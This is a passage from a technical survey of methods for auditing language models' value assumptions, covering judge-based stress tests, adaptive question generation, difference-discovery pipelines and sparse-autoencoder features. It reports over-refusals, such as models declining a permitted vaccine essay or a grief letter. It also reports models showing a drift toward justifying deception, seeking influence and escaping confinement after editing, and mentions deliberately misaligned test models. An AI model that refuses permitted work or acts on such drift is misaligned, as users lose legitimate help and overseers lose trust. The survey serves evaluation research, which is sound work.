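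In another of their cases, which is closer to the subject of value assumptions, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and both broke the rule against having an agenda. Any advice on this question would probably carry some value assumption.

The compliance results depend on judges that often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of answers on average. Judges that flagged answers at random, at the same overall rate, would agree on about 52%. Kappa is therefore

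(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

The researchers call this moderate and attribute most disagreements to different readings of the principles. For example, one answer offered a homeschooling parent a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 found this acceptable because the answer contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the deliberate omission. The judges were also not independent of the models being tested, since all three were among the twelve that had answered the questions, and o3 judged its own answers.

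Searching for disagreement between models cannot find an assumption they all share. All five OpenAI models, for example, refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although no topic is off limits under the Model Spec. Their disagreement score was low, and only comparing their responses with the Model Spec revealed the conflict.

### How good the questions are

*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post by Tim on the forum LessWrong, reused 43,960 of the high-disagreement scenarios. Tim judged the questions to be of reasonable quality but found some of the value labels hard to interpret. The difficulty is visible in one of his examples, where a volunteer on a cold case asks how police can recover files from a suspected child predator's wiped hard drive, and the two seed values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, saying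 that such work needs proper legal authority and trained experts. Its response scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. The refusal seems to have been mainly about unauthorised or botched forensic work, which neither score measures.

Tim also tested whether the labels predict anything. He treated each scenario as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value a strength θ and sets the probability that value A beats value B at

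P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

with an extra term for the way the user's question leans. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" was 7.10 points stronger than "narrative restraint", so without a leaning question the formula gives it a 99.9% chance of winning. For GPT-4.1 mini the gap was 1.73, which gives 85%.

He then fitted the strengths on 90% of the scenarios and predicted the rest, repeating this 50 times. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% to 64% for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. The lower accuracy may mean that those three models have no stable order of priorities. It may instead mean that a label such as "legal justice" covers several different things, which would be the jingle fallacy again, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

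### Questions that adapt to the models

The stress test wrote its questions first and looked for disagreement afterwards. Adaptive methods use the models' answers to decide what to ask next.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, developed generative evolving testing, or GETA, because fixed tests wear out. Questions leak into training data, and newer models pass nearly all of them. GETA borrows a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model *i* gives an acceptable answer to item *j* is

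p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_j (a_i − b_j)))

Here *a* is how well the model conforms to the values being tested, *b* is the item's difficulty and *c* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The information an item provides about the model is proportional to c²p(1 − p). If *c* is 1 and *a* is 2, an easy item with *b* = 0 has p = 0.88 and yields 0.10. An item with *b* = 2 has p = 0.50 and yields 0.25, about two and a half times as much information.

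The procedure begins with existing test items and the answers that various models gave to them. From these, Jiang and colleagues train a language model to write items of a requested difficulty, along with networks that estimate each item's difficulty and each model's conformity. They then repeat four steps:

1. Estimate a model's conformity from its answers so far.
2. Generate new items whose difficulty should match that estimate.
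3. Give the items to all the models and work out how difficult they really were.
4. Use the items that hit the target to update the estimate, and use those that missed badly to retrain the generator.

The retraining lets the generator produce harder items than the ones it started with. Jiang and colleagues report that GETA's results match models' performance on unseen items more closely than the results of earlier methods do.

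All this depends on someone having decided which answers are acceptable. The static benchmarks that GETA is meant to improve on cover social bias, ethics and toxicity, where researchers think they can tell right answers from wrong ones. The care-home answer and the move-in answer are both acceptable, so GETA would have nothing to score. It can generate harder questions about a known standard, but it doesn't change the standard.

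*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) searches for questions on which models express different values, without treating any answer as right. In the later conference abstract, the researchers criticize existing tests for mostly capturing safety values that all models share. The search starts from broad topics such as overworking or renewable energy. Several models give their opinions on a question, a classifier labels each opinion with Schwartz's values, and a language model rewrites the question to make the labels differ more. The search then branches out from the most promising questions. Models with more recent training data bring in more recent events, such as the California wildfires.

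The main quantity it tries to increase is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = Σ αᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p_M), with p_M = Σ αᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ describes how often model *i* expresses each value, αᵢ is the model's weight, p_M is the weighted average over all models, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. Take two models with equal weight. If one always expresses tradition and the other always expresses self-direction, the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum for two models. If both express the same mixture, it is 0.

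A second term in the objective rewards answers whose values differ from those already in the question. Without it, the search might settle on loaded questions such as "Isn't it a child's duty to look after their parents?", which could lead any model to talk about tradition. The formula Duan and colleagues give for the practical score subtracts this term instead of adding it, which would penalize such answers, so one of the two formulas probably contains an error.

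The search produced 12,310 questions, which Duan and colleagues used to compare 16 models. Two graduate students rated 50 of them alongside general questions written by people. On a scale from 1 to 3, the generated questions averaged 2.47 for controversy and the human-written ones averaged 1.88. The researchers also tested the scoring by telling OpenAI's o3-mini to reflect one Schwartz value at a time. Its average score on the chosen value rose from 76 to 99, while scores on opposing values fell to 41. The test can therefore detect deliberate changes in the ten values it measures.

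AdAEM generates more of its test material than GETA does, because its search produces the topics. It might produce a question nobody had thought of, such as "Should cities pay adult children to nurse their parents?", and then report the result as differences in benevolence and tradition. An auditor could learn more by reading the questions and opinions directly. One part of the practical score rewards opinions that differ in meaning whether or not their Schwartz labels differ, so a question that divides the models over something outside Schwartz's list of values has some chance of being kept.

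### Petri and Bloom

Real conversations usually last longer than one question and answer. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model as an auditor that talks to the model under test over several turns. According to Tim, the auditor can also simulate a whole working environment, including tools, and an automated grader then scores the transcript on several dimensions. People give the auditor seed instructions about what to probe, and the grader needs instructions about what to score.

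Tim used Petri to check whether the priorities he had found in single answers also held in conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 selected twenty pairs of values on which the Bradley–Terry model predicted clear preferences, and he ran each pair four times, for about $150 in total. In these conversations, each model favoured the predicted value more often than chance. Differences between models also held in conversation for some pairs of models but not for others. The test was easy because he had picked four models with high accuracy scores and pairs with large expected differences.

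Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool in *Bloom* that is deliberately narrower than open-ended auditing. A researcher specifies a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. They report results for four behaviours on 16 models, a strong correlation between the tool's scores and their own hand labels, and reliable separation of ordinary models from ones they had deliberately misaligned. Bloom could be a quick way to test for an assumption that another method had found. For example, a researcher who suspected that models plan for old parents without consulting them could describe that behaviour to Bloom and get a rate for each model.

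### New conflicts or new values

The methods divide the work between people and models as follows.

| Method | What people supply | What a model invents |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 evaluation set | Categories of behaviour | Statements |
| AIRiskDilemmas | Short questions and 16 values | Situations, and the match between actions and values |
| Stress test | A list of 3,307 values | Situations and scoring rubrics |
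| GETA | Existing items and a standard for acceptable answers | Items of a chosen difficulty |
| AdAEM | Broad topics and Schwartz's ten values | Specific topics and questions |
| Petri | Seed instructions and scoring dimensions | Environments and conversations |
| Bloom | One behaviour | Scenarios |

One can object that these methods find new conflicts between known values but never a new value, because the dimensions are always in the middle column. If the stress test paired "career growth" with "family harmony", it might well produce the father's case. The result could be unexpected and previously unreported for those models, but the scores would still measure career growth and family harmony.

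The objection applies less to a list of 3,307 values than to a list of ten. Few auditors would have thought to ask whether a model prefers restraint or drama in fiction, and the long list made that difference easy to find. But the list came from conversations with Claude, so a value that Claude never expresses could not become a seed.

Zhang and colleagues have a better reply, because they did not limit their analysis of the answers to the seeds. They had Claude 4 Opus name, in its own words, the values that each model expressed distinctively in a scenario, and these labels can go well beyond the original pair. In one scenario, a user whose father has died asks for a letter in his voice, with his pet name for the user and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models declined, and the reason given in the printed answer is that this might blur important boundaries during grief. That is an assumption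 about how people ought to mourn, and a labeller using its own words could have named it regardless of the two seeds.

The reply only partly succeeds, because of what happened before and after the labelling. The researchers counted values only in scenarios that had passed the disagreement filter, which uses only the two seed scores. Suppose that half the models ask what the old father wants and half do not, but all twelve score 4 on career growth and 4 on family harmony. D is then 0, and the filter removes the scenario before the free labels are counted.

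After the labelling, the researchers used embeddings to assign each free label to the closest of 26 existing categories, however poor the fit. "Gives the father a say" might end up under "ethical responsibility", together with many labels that have nothing to do with old people. The published comparison is therefore broad, finding that Claude models more often express ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Any labels that went beyond the seeds lost their detail when they were assigned to these categories.

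Both problems would take fairly little work to fix. Researchers could label a random sample of scenarios, including those with low disagreement, and set aside every label whose similarity to its closest category falls below a fixed threshold. They would then need to regress these labels against known axes, as with any other candidate.

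## Machine-generated hypotheses about how two models differ

All the model-written tests needed a value, a topic or a behaviour to start from. An auditor can instead start with two models' answers and have a language model describe how they differ. If one model tends to recommend care homes and the other tends to recommend that children take their father in, a language model that reads twenty answers from each may mention this difference, even if nobody suspected it beforehand. Another model or a group of people then checks each proposed difference on more text.

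### D5: propose, then check

The design took its present form in D5, the system that Zhong and colleagues tested on planted differences. A user might compare the reviews of two airlines to find out what passengers complain about, or compare the outputs of two language models.

D5 sets aside half of each body of text. It uses a classifier to pick the texts most typical of each body from the other half, and gives them in small batches to a proposer (GPT-3 or GPT-4) until it has 60 hypotheses. Each hypothesis, such as "mentions children or family", must be true or false of a single text. A smaller model, Flan-T5, then judges every hypothesis against texts from the same half, and D5 discards any that aren't clearly true more often of one body than the other. People can do a final check on the half that D5 set aside.

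A good discovery has to be valid and relevant. Validity is defined as

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over texts in A) − (average of T(h, x) over texts in B)

where T(h, x) is how certain three crowd workers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, that hypothesis *h* is true of text *x*. If "expects relatives to provide the care" is clearly true of 70% of one model's answers and 45% of the other's, and clearly false of the rest, V is 0.25. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2 for how directly the discovery bears on the goal. If the goal is to learn which writing style earns high marks, the statement that the better essays "achieve higher scores" is perfectly valid and useless.

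Poor wording can also make a check meaningless. In a comparison of American Airlines with Delta, the proposer suggested the hypothesis "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly", which would almost never be true of a Delta review, however rude Delta's staff were. A hypothesis comparing two language models would have the same problem if it named one of them.

Zhong and colleagues spent nine months collecting their 675 real problems, which average about 17,000 texts on each side. Of these problems, 278 come from the social sciences and 131 from machine learning.

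Supplying a goal helped on both the real and the synthetic problems. Without it, the best version's accuracy on the synthetic problems fell from 27% to 15%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a system without the goal has to guess which of the two planted differences to report. The real problems are better evidence. The three researchers who rated hypotheses for novelty also rated their relevance, without knowing which ones the proposer had written with a goal. They rated 79% of the goal-directed hypotheses fully relevant, compared with 52% of the others. Crowd workers saw a much smaller difference. Their average relevance ratings were 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without it, compared with 1.68 and 1.20 from the researchers.

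In an audit of values, a goal such as "find differences in what the answers treat as normal" should help to exclude formatting differences, such as the use of bold type. The goal "find out who these models think should look after old people" would probably produce even more relevant hypotheses, but an auditor could write it only after thinking of care for old people as a dimension to test.

The human check showed that an automatic check can overstate a difference. Flan-T5's estimate of validity was higher than the crowd workers' for all 13 discoveries that survived the human check, and at least twice as high for 11 of them. One discovery was that Trump's speeches on immigrants refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Obama's do. Flan-T5 put the gap at 0.19 and the crowd workers at 0.09. Flan-T5's estimates were probably higher because it judged texts from the half that the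 proposer had drawn on, so some hypotheses fitted those texts by chance. However, human checking is expensive. The 21 discoveries that went to crowd workers cost about $1,500 to check, or roughly $70 each.

Even a valid discovery can mislead. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention all kinds of people more often. The crowd workers might also have read family into women's accounts because they associate women with family.

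### VibeCheck and the pull towards style

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to pairs of language models that answer the same prompts. They call an axis of difference, such as formal to friendly, a vibe. GPT-4o reads a few prompts at a time with both models' answers and proposes axes, describing the low and high end of each. The system merges near-duplicate axes. Two judge models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, then decide which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

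The researchers evaluate the axes with three measures. The judges have to agree on where the answers fall, with a kappa of at least 0.2. The axis also has to tell the models apart, which the separability score measures:

sep = (1/n) Σ νᵢ

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and νᵢ is 1 if model A's answer to prompt *i* is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers tie or the axis doesn't apply. An axis needs a score of at least 0.05 to stay on the list. The last measure is how accurately the axes together predict which answer users preferred.

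To find axes it has missed, VibeCheck fits a classifier that uses the axis scores to predict which model wrote which answer. It then sends GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier got wrong and asks for axes not yet on the list. After three to five rounds, new axes no longer reduced the errors by much.

Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's output with an earlier study in which 200 people had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. That study made ten observations, including that GPT-3.5 wrote more formally and expressed less emotion. VibeCheck's top ten axes matched eight of them, although three of the axes were versions of "longer and more detailed". VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts and that it sticks to the literal question while people stray from it. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, GPT-4o, missed these differences because it may share the same weaknesses.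 A proposer could overlook a value assumption for the same reason, which is one reason to compare the models' learned features as well.

The VibeCheck paper also compares its method with a preset list of ten axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers, which works much like a written record of expectations. The test used data from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts, and compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. VibeCheck's axes identified the model 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three, compared with 72% for the preset list. Both sets of axes predicted users' preferences about 61% of the time, so VibeCheck's search revealed more about how the models differed but hardly anything more about what users liked.

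The axes that VibeCheck found can be matched roughly with the preset ones as follows.

| Axis that VibeCheck found | Closest preset axis | Style or values |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or professional tone | Emotional tone | Style |
| Bold and italics | None | Style |
| Inviting the user to respond | Engagement | Style |
| Markdown formatting | None | Style |
| Number of examples | Detail and elaboration | Style |
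| Humour | Humour and playfulness | Style |
| Personal pronouns | None | Style |
| Comments on ethics | None | Partly values |
| Admitting limitations | Assertiveness | Partly values |
| Formality | Formality | Style |

The axis for comments on ethics is the clearest finding about values that was missing from the preset list. Llama commented on ethics less than GPT-4 and Claude did, and users tended to prefer answers with fewer such comments. But the axis measures only whether an answer raises ethical considerations, not which ethical view it rests on. The care-home answer and the move-in answer would score the same if neither commented on ethics. The axis for admitting limitations may partly reflect a judgement about honesty, but it could equally reflect a habit of phrasing.

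The separability score favours style because it averages over the whole prompt bank. Suppose 1% of the prompts concern ageing parents, and one model always expects the children to provide the care while the other never does. The axis scores 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so its separability is 0.01 and VibeCheck drops it. Bold type can appear in almost any answer, so VibeCheck would keep a much weaker difference in how the models use it. A prompt bank of only family advice would solve the problem for the care axis, but someone would have to choose that topic.

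Two models can also be distinguishable without differing in values. On mathematics problems that both models had solved correctly, five axes about layout and explanation were enough to distinguish GPT-4o from Llama 405B 97% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated runs can return different axes, so a single run is weak evidence that a difference is absent.

### Testing each hypothesis

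*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a modified copy of itself. A developer who changes a model for one purpose may accidentally alter its value assumptions.

Pope and colleagues criticise two earlier methods, VibeCheck and Report Cards (a 2024 method that writes qualitative summaries of a model's behaviour), for neither aligning the prompts nor testing their findings rigorously. This seems harsh on VibeCheck, which gives both models the same prompts and measures accuracy on new ones. But VibeCheck selects axes by fixed cut-offs and doesn't correct for the number of axes it tries, whereas Pope and colleagues correct for the number of hypotheses they test.

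Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Sort the prompts into groups of similar meaning by clustering their embeddings, or use the categories that a dataset already has.
2. Run both models on every prompt with the same settings, and reserve some of the prompts for checking.
3. For each group, give GPT-5 twenty answers from each model and have it write one hypothesis of at most 100 words, with an instruction to put content before style.
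4. Give a cheaper judge model, Qwen3-Next 80B, the hypothesis and one reserved answer with its prompt, hide which model wrote the answer, and ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the first model.
5. Test whether the scores separate the two models better than chance would.
6. Have GPT-5 summarise the hypotheses that pass as a list of themes.

If the questions in one group were all about ageing parents, the third step might produce "Model 1 recommends professional care, while Model 2 asks which child has room". It probably wouldn't produce "both models leave the father out", because that doesn't distinguish the models. The whole process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

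GPT-5 tends to rediscover the most obvious difference in group after group, so the pipeline occasionally summarises the themes of earlier hypotheses and prompts GPT-5 to look for others. When Pope and colleagues turned this step off in one comparison, 124 of 135 hypotheses passed instead of 117. The hypotheses also separated the models slightly better, but their wording overlapped more.

The fifth step uses AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from Model 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from Model 2, with ties counting as half. Suppose the judge gives three answers from Model 1 scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three from Model 2 scores of 60, 30 and 20. Model 1's answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairings of a Model 1 answer with a Model 2 answer, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A hypothesis that doesn't help the judge has an expected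 AUC of 0.5.

The Mann–Whitney test calculates how often chance alone would produce an AUC at least as high as the one observed. For a worthless hypothesis and *N* scored answers, half from each model, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

1 / √(3N)

With 80 answers, the standard deviation of the AUC expected by chance is 0.065, so an AUC of 0.60 is about one and a half standard deviations above chance and could easily be luck. With 400 answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.029, and the same AUC is about three and a half above chance.

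Testing many hypotheses creates another problem. If all 135 hypotheses in a run were worthless, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

The procedure accepts the hypothesis at that rank and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value. It aims to keep false discoveries to no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses, on average. If only one of the 135 hypotheses reflects a real difference, it needs a p-value below about 0.0004. If 41 pass, the largest of their p-values can be no higher than 0.015.

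Zhong and colleagues used the same procedure with a 10% limit, but only on the 21 discoveries they selected by hand. Pope and colleagues apply it to every hypothesis in a run, so the error rate covers the whole search. A false discovery here means a hypothesis that doesn't help the judge tell the models apart. The procedure does not test whether the description is accurate.

### The 36 injected personas

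Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer like a particular person. They used 36 personas, including a believer in Hinduism, a supporter of gun rights and someone "interested in acquiring power". The prompts presented statements and asked whether the model would say them. There were 36 groups of prompts, one for each persona, and the results exclude the group that matches the persona given to the copy.

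Almost every group (98.8%) produced a hypothesis that passed. The mean AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether each hypothesis named the injected trait. In all four runs for each persona, at least one hypothesis did, and on average 65% of groups produced one. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, the judge agreed with two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

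Individual results varied widely around the average. The wish to influence the world appeared in hypotheses from 88% of the groups and belief in Confucianism in 87%, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, possibly because Gemini tended to avoid playing that role. Support for gun rights appeared in 46%, probably because few statements on other subjects lead the model to mention guns.

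These recovery rates probably overstate how well the method works. The personas and the prompts come from the same 2022 evaluation dataset, so the prompt bank was bound to contain statements close to each injected trait. For the persona that wanted a large following, for instance, the bank had another group of statements about wanting to be popular. An assumption that nobody has listed would have no matching category. The researchers also chose these 36 of the dataset's 135 categories because they show up clearly in free text.

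The instruction to play a person may also have made detection easier. In one example, the ordinary Gemini responded that as an AI it had no personal opinions, while the Hindu persona cited the Vedas. A model playing any persona would drop the remark about being an AI, whatever the persona's values. A hypothesis that one model "speaks as a neutral AI" could therefore pass in almost every group without identifying any difference related to Hinduism.

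### What a validated hypothesis establishes

This may help to explain the gap between the 98.8% of groups with a validated hypothesis and the 65% that named the trait. The hypotheses that did not name the trait still had a mean AUC of 0.90 within their group and 0.82 across groups. Pope and colleagues report that they usually described related but less specific traits, so about a third of the validated hypotheses described a correlate of the change that the researchers had made. The researchers could see this because they had injected the persona and knew the right answer. In a real audit nobody would know it, and a high AUC would not show whether a hypothesis described the actual change or a correlate.

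Suppose the pipeline reports that "Model 1 defers to the children's convenience, writes at length and recommends paid care". The judge might identify Model 1 from the length alone, so the hypothesis would pass even if the claim about convenience were wrong. Pope and colleagues accept that a validated hypothesis can contain inaccurate clauses, and that the test encourages hypotheses that combine several clues. When they shortened a hypothesis about narcissism by hand to its main point, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, but the AUC of another shortened hypothesis, about LGBTQ rights, stayed about the same.

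D5's check is stricter in this respect because it tests whether the statement is true of each text, while Pope and colleagues' judge only has to pick which model the text resembles. An auditor could combine the two by splitting a validated hypothesis into single claims and having a judge model label each answer for one claim at a time. If "defers to the children's convenience" were equally common in both models' answers, the auditor could drop that claim and keep the rest.

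### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then examined three changes that developers make in practice. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Knowledge editing altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B by changing its weights directly. Unlearning meant fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The models are small and, by 2026, old, so the specific side effects may not carry over to current models.

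They used three prompt banks: the statements from all 135 categories of the 2022 set; BOLD, a set of openings of Wikipedia sentences about subjects such as professions and religions; and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The numbers of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Change to the model | 2022 statements (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
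|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The judge scored 120 answers per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. More answers make small differences easier to detect, so a weaker test does not explain the low counts for unlearning.

Distillation predictably made the model reason step by step. It also changed how the model responded to statements about ethics. The distilled model more often supported human oversight, rejected harm and stressed honesty, while the original sometimes entertained secrecy or power-seeking. Pope and colleagues call this change less obvious but say it makes sense in hindsight, because DeepSeek's training relied heavily on human feedback. Without a list of expectations written before the run, it is hard to judge how unexpected the change was.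 The original also drifted into anecdotes and contradicted itself, so some of the difference may be in coherence rather than values.

A smaller finding is closer to an unstated default. Six hypotheses supported the theme that the distilled model sometimes used the Chinese government's political language, while the original stayed closer to American organisations and advocacy. One came from responses to statements about narcissism, in which the distilled model mentioned the "Chinese Dream", something a narcissism questionnaire would have no item to measure.

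The questionnaire score for narcissism barely changed: the model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements rose by 0.04. The pipeline's hypothesis for the same statements, however, had an AUC of 0.90. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the score misses a change in the character of the answers. But the hypothesis is mainly that the distilled model turns each statement into a step-by-step analysis, so the model may well have become hardly any more narcissistic, as the score suggests.

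Knowledge editing had stranger effects. The edited model often changed the subject to human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it presented entertainers as exiles and political prisoners. The edits included the answers "Tirana" and "Tajikistan" to questions about where two people lived when they died, and these apparently affected far more than the intended facts. The edited model also turned open questions into psychological tests with rating scales. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the question format of the edits.

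The most important claim about value assumptions is that the edited model became more likely to justify deception and to pursue influence regardless of the consequences. Its answers to the 2022 statements, scored as yes or no, had changed by an average of only 0.015, so a targeted probe would have shown no change. If the claim is correct, it is a good argument for open-ended search.

The evidence for "ethical drift" is thin. The hypothesis about entertainers had an AUC of 0.88, but those about deception, maximising one's impact and escaping confinement had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.60, close to the lowest value that passed. Using a different judge could easily remove them. When Pope and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, the average number of validated hypotheses per prompt bank for the edited model fell from 29.3 to 14, and with GPT-5 nano it fell to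 16.7. The theme itself comes from GPT-5's summary and was not tested, because the pipeline tests only individual hypotheses. The answers were also limited to 112 tokens, too short for most advice about an ageing father.

There was no sign that unlearning changed the model's values. On BOLD, the model meant to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors about unrelated people and religions, though the highest AUC was only 0.64. None of the validated hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect appeared only with prompts that asked for facts about particular people and subjects, so an auditor using only the other two prompt banks would have found almost nothing.

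For the 2022 statements, GPT-5 wrote the required 135 hypotheses in each run, and none passed. Pope and colleagues treat this as a check that the pipeline doesn't invent differences. The hypotheses' mean AUC was 0.50, as one would expect if GPT-5 had been describing noise. This is reassuring about false positives, although comparing two identical copies of a model would be a cleaner test.

The pipeline might miss some real differences. On statements about utilitarianism, the yes-or-no score fell by 0.089 after unlearning, a larger change than the one for narcissism after distillation. GPT-5 also hypothesized that the original model was more straightforwardly utilitarian, but this hypothesis had an AUC of 0.54 and failed the test. Pope and colleagues count this rejection as correct. But the difference could also be real and too small for the test to confirm. If only one of 135 hypotheses is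 real, it needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, even with 400 scored answers.

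## Differences found in learned features

In Pope and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 read forty answers and then wrote a hypothesis, so the pipeline could test only differences that GPT-5 had noticed. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of features from text before the audit begins, without anyone specifying what they should be. A program then compares every feature across two models' answers, and someone has to name only the few that differ.

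The network receives *x*, the list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal activity at one token, and computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where σ usually sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights until x̂ is close to *x*, while allowing only a few entries of *a* to differ from zero at any token. Each entry is one feature. Because few features can be active together, they tend to specialise, so that one responds to mentions of dogs and another to slang. With varied enough training text, one might respond to statements that children owe their parents care.

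An auditor can apply this tool to the audited models' output text or to their internal activity. To analyze output text, the auditor has a separate model read the answers and uses that model's features to describe them. The answers can come from any model, including one that runs only on its developer's servers. Analyzing internal activity requires the audited models' weights, but it also lets the auditor strengthen or weaken a feature inside a model and see how the answers change.

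### Reading answers with one model's features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the output-text approach. (They are not the group behind GETA.) Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, and the interpretability company Goodfire had already trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on its activity. The comparison has six steps:

1. Feed every answer to the reader model and record each feature's activation at every token.
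2. Keep only the highest activation of each feature in each answer. The resulting list of numbers is the answer's "SAE embedding".
3. For each feature, work out the share of each model's answers in which it is active.
4. Subtract one share from the other and keep up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below three percentage points.
5. Have a language model relabel these features from examples and condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
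6. Have a judge model check each hypothesis on all the answers.

With the highest activation, a single sentence asking what the father wants counts as much as a whole answer about his wishes. That sentence would barely affect an average over all the tokens. But the highest activation shows whether an idea appears and little about how much weight it has in the answer.

With more than two models, the method subtracts the highest share among the other models from the target's share. If the target recommends paid carers in 60% of its answers and the others range from 10% to 55%, the difference is only five percentage points. This rule hides habits that the target shares with another model. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the target, GPT-5 was among the other models, so any assumption that both had acquired from OpenAI would have largely cancelled out.

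Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on known differences. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with those of films in other genres, and ordinary chat answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored the top five features against the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the "casual" tone the top feature was casual slang, but for the "imaginative" tone it was groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0.

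The simpler alternative, showing GPT-5 both collections and asking for the main difference in one sentence, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. The grader was instructed to use the closest match when a description listed several items, which probably helped the five feature labels more than the single sentence. So the features recover obvious differences about as well as a strong language model, or somewhat worse. Their advantage must be in cost or in harder comparisons.

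### Ten models and ten differences

The harder test used ten models, most of them from 2025, and 1,000 chat prompts. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each with the other nine. These are all the differences the judge model confirmed, with the gap to the next-highest model.

| Target | What its answers do more often | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Offer further help | 46.3 |
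| Grok 4 | Ask for more context | 45.6 |
| Grok 4 | Qualify how reliable the information is | 20.4 |
| Grok 4 | Admit to a possible misunderstanding | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Use tables | 38.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contain garbled characters | 35.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Use mathematical or other technical symbols | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Give a short, direct answer first | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open with an eager "Of course!" or similar | 50.9 |
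| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agree sarcastically, especially in role play | 1.2 |

None of the ten is about how people should live, but Grok 4's requests for context do bear on value assumptions. One example used a riddle about eggs in a carton, where the question was how many had left "the basket". Grok 4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket, answered several possible readings and asked for more detail. A model that treated the father's case the same way might ask where he lives, what the family can afford and what he wants, and would then need to assume less.

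The language-model baselines, which used a VibeCheck-style proposer, also found Grok 4's most common habit, and one of them reported a 46.1-point gap for closing with an invitation to continue. The features' hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' hypotheses did. In the ten-model comparisons, more of the features' hypotheses also passed the check, but in comparisons of only two sets of answers, both kinds passed about equally often.

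The feature method's clearer advantage is that it processes fewer tokens. For the ten-model comparisons, it processed 3.5 million tokens, while the two baselines processed 25.3 and 27.5 million. In comparisons of two sets of answers, the baselines processed close to twice as many tokens as the feature method, which gives the range of 2 to 8 times that Jiang and colleagues report. The difference grows with the number of models because the reader model needs to read each answer only once, while a proposer must reread it for every new comparison. These figures count tokens, not money, and exclude the compute used to train the autoencoder.

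### Looking for pairs of features

Like VibeCheck's cut-off, the three-point threshold in the fourth step removes assumptions that affect only a rare topic. Jiang and colleagues have another technique that could help. It looks for two features that appear together more often than chance would predict, such as one in the prompt and one in the answer. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

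NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

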